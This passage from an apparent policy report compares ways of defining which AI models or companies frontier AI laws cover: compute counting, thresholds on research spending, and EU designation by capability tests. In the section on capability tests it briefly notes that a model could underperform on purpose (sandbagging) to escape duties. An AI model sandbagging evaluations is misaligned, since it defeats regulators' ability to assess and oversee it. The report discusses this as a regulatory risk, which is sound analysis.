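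*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would also widen the count, in this case to include more of the compute that developers use before release. It recommends counting parent models used in distillation, discarded branches and repeated computation, because developers could otherwise leave out much of their work. In the earlier distillation example, the student's total would rise from 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to more than 2 × 10²⁶. The same rule would count a tiny student as a frontier model, unless the rule also set a minimum cost, like the $5 million in New York's 2025 bill.

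### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only illustrative.

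Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicines. Nothing a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory makes that drug riskier, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks. A rule about individual models would miss an employee sabotaging a safety system, a foreign government stealing a secret training method, or dozens of small models, each below a compute threshold, working together as one system.

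The approach also avoids arguments about what counts as training. The paper raises questions about how a law should treat failed runs, a model that keeps learning from its users, and a new design that an AI system discovered. If a regulated model invents a way to train its successor with much less compute, the successor could fall below the threshold. States might answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. The European Commission settled some of them, including how to treat synthetic data and failed experiments, in guidelines published eleven days after the paper.

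Under a rule that covers companies by their research spending, the regulator could examine a covered company's reinforcement learning, its scaffolds and its use of large amounts of compute when running models. The rule would miss work done by anyone below the spending trigger. Thomson Reuters spent roughly $40 million on its whole programme, a twenty-fifth of the suggested trigger. Land, who combined models from three companies into a stronger system, worked alone. Someone who downloads an open model may spend nothing on research.

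Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that they are targeting new dangers, which should appear first at the five to ten American companies with the most advanced systems. Regulators would learn about those dangers before smaller developers could reproduce them. That is a good argument for using company size to get early warning, but company size offers less control once the same ability costs less.

A spending threshold would also require accountants at large technology companies to decide which salaries and chips count toward advanced AI. Their decisions would matter for companies near a $1 billion threshold, but hardly for OpenAI, whose research compute alone cost about $5 billion in 2024, according to Epoch's estimate.

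State law has moved only a little in this direction. California's $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or intend to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with $2 billion in revenue and a model at 8 × 10²⁵ has no duties under SB 53, however good its scaffolds are. The revenue test therefore only removes companies from the group the compute test selects. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could instead require a company to meet just one of two conditions, which would add companies.

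In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. According to Lawfare, the federal executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members under the supervision of a government agency. The rules would bind all frontier AI developers, so someone would still have to define which companies those are.

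### Designating a model by what it can do

The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. The Act's test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have them.

A model that falls outside that presumption can still qualify in two ways. It can qualify on the basis of technical tools and methods, including benchmarks. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that this could catch a student model whose developer used distillation to stay below the threshold. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria that include its size, training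 data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

Whether the Commission had designated any model below the threshold by December 2026 is unclear.

A designation based on capability would require a definition of "match". DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on competition maths but did much worse on factual questions, so a lawyer for either side could pick the test that helped their case.

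The token budget matters as much as the test. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with a fourteenth as many. If the Commission allowed 200,000 tokens, the smaller models would miss that score and avoid the duties, but with 2 million they would match the larger ones. Scaffolds also affect scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently in two harnesses.

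A designation that could survive a challenge would therefore need to specify:

- the version of the model and its reasoning setting;
- the tests, and the advanced models that serve as the comparison;
- the tokens or money allowed for each task, the number of attempts and how testers choose the final answer;
- the scaffold and tools, and whether testers may train the model further;
- the score that counts as a match, with a margin for chance.

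Regulators could set the testing budget at what a capable attacker might spend, and publish scores at several budgets to show where the model catches up. But they would still be testing with today's scaffolds, and someone could build a better one the following month.

Heim and Koessler would not use capability tests to decide which models to examine in the first place, because the tests can't be run before training. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the result, and failing to find an ability does not prove that a model lacks it. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, companies have a reason not to look for one. Regulators currently get most of their information from those companies.

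Cost is another obstacle. Testing 1,000 models as thoroughly as Epoch tested Astra on Erdős's problems, at over $220,000 each, would cost more than $220 million, though smaller models would be cheaper to run. The usual answer is to combine the approaches. Most models would be selected for testing by compute or company spending, and the Commission could reserve its power to designate models for the few below the threshold that do unexpectedly well on public benchmarks. This works best for open models, because officials can download and test them without the developer's help.

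The Act's definition would still cause problems over time. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" models as a group that changes as better ones appear, so a small model that matched them in 2025 might no longer do so by 2027, while remaining just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack.
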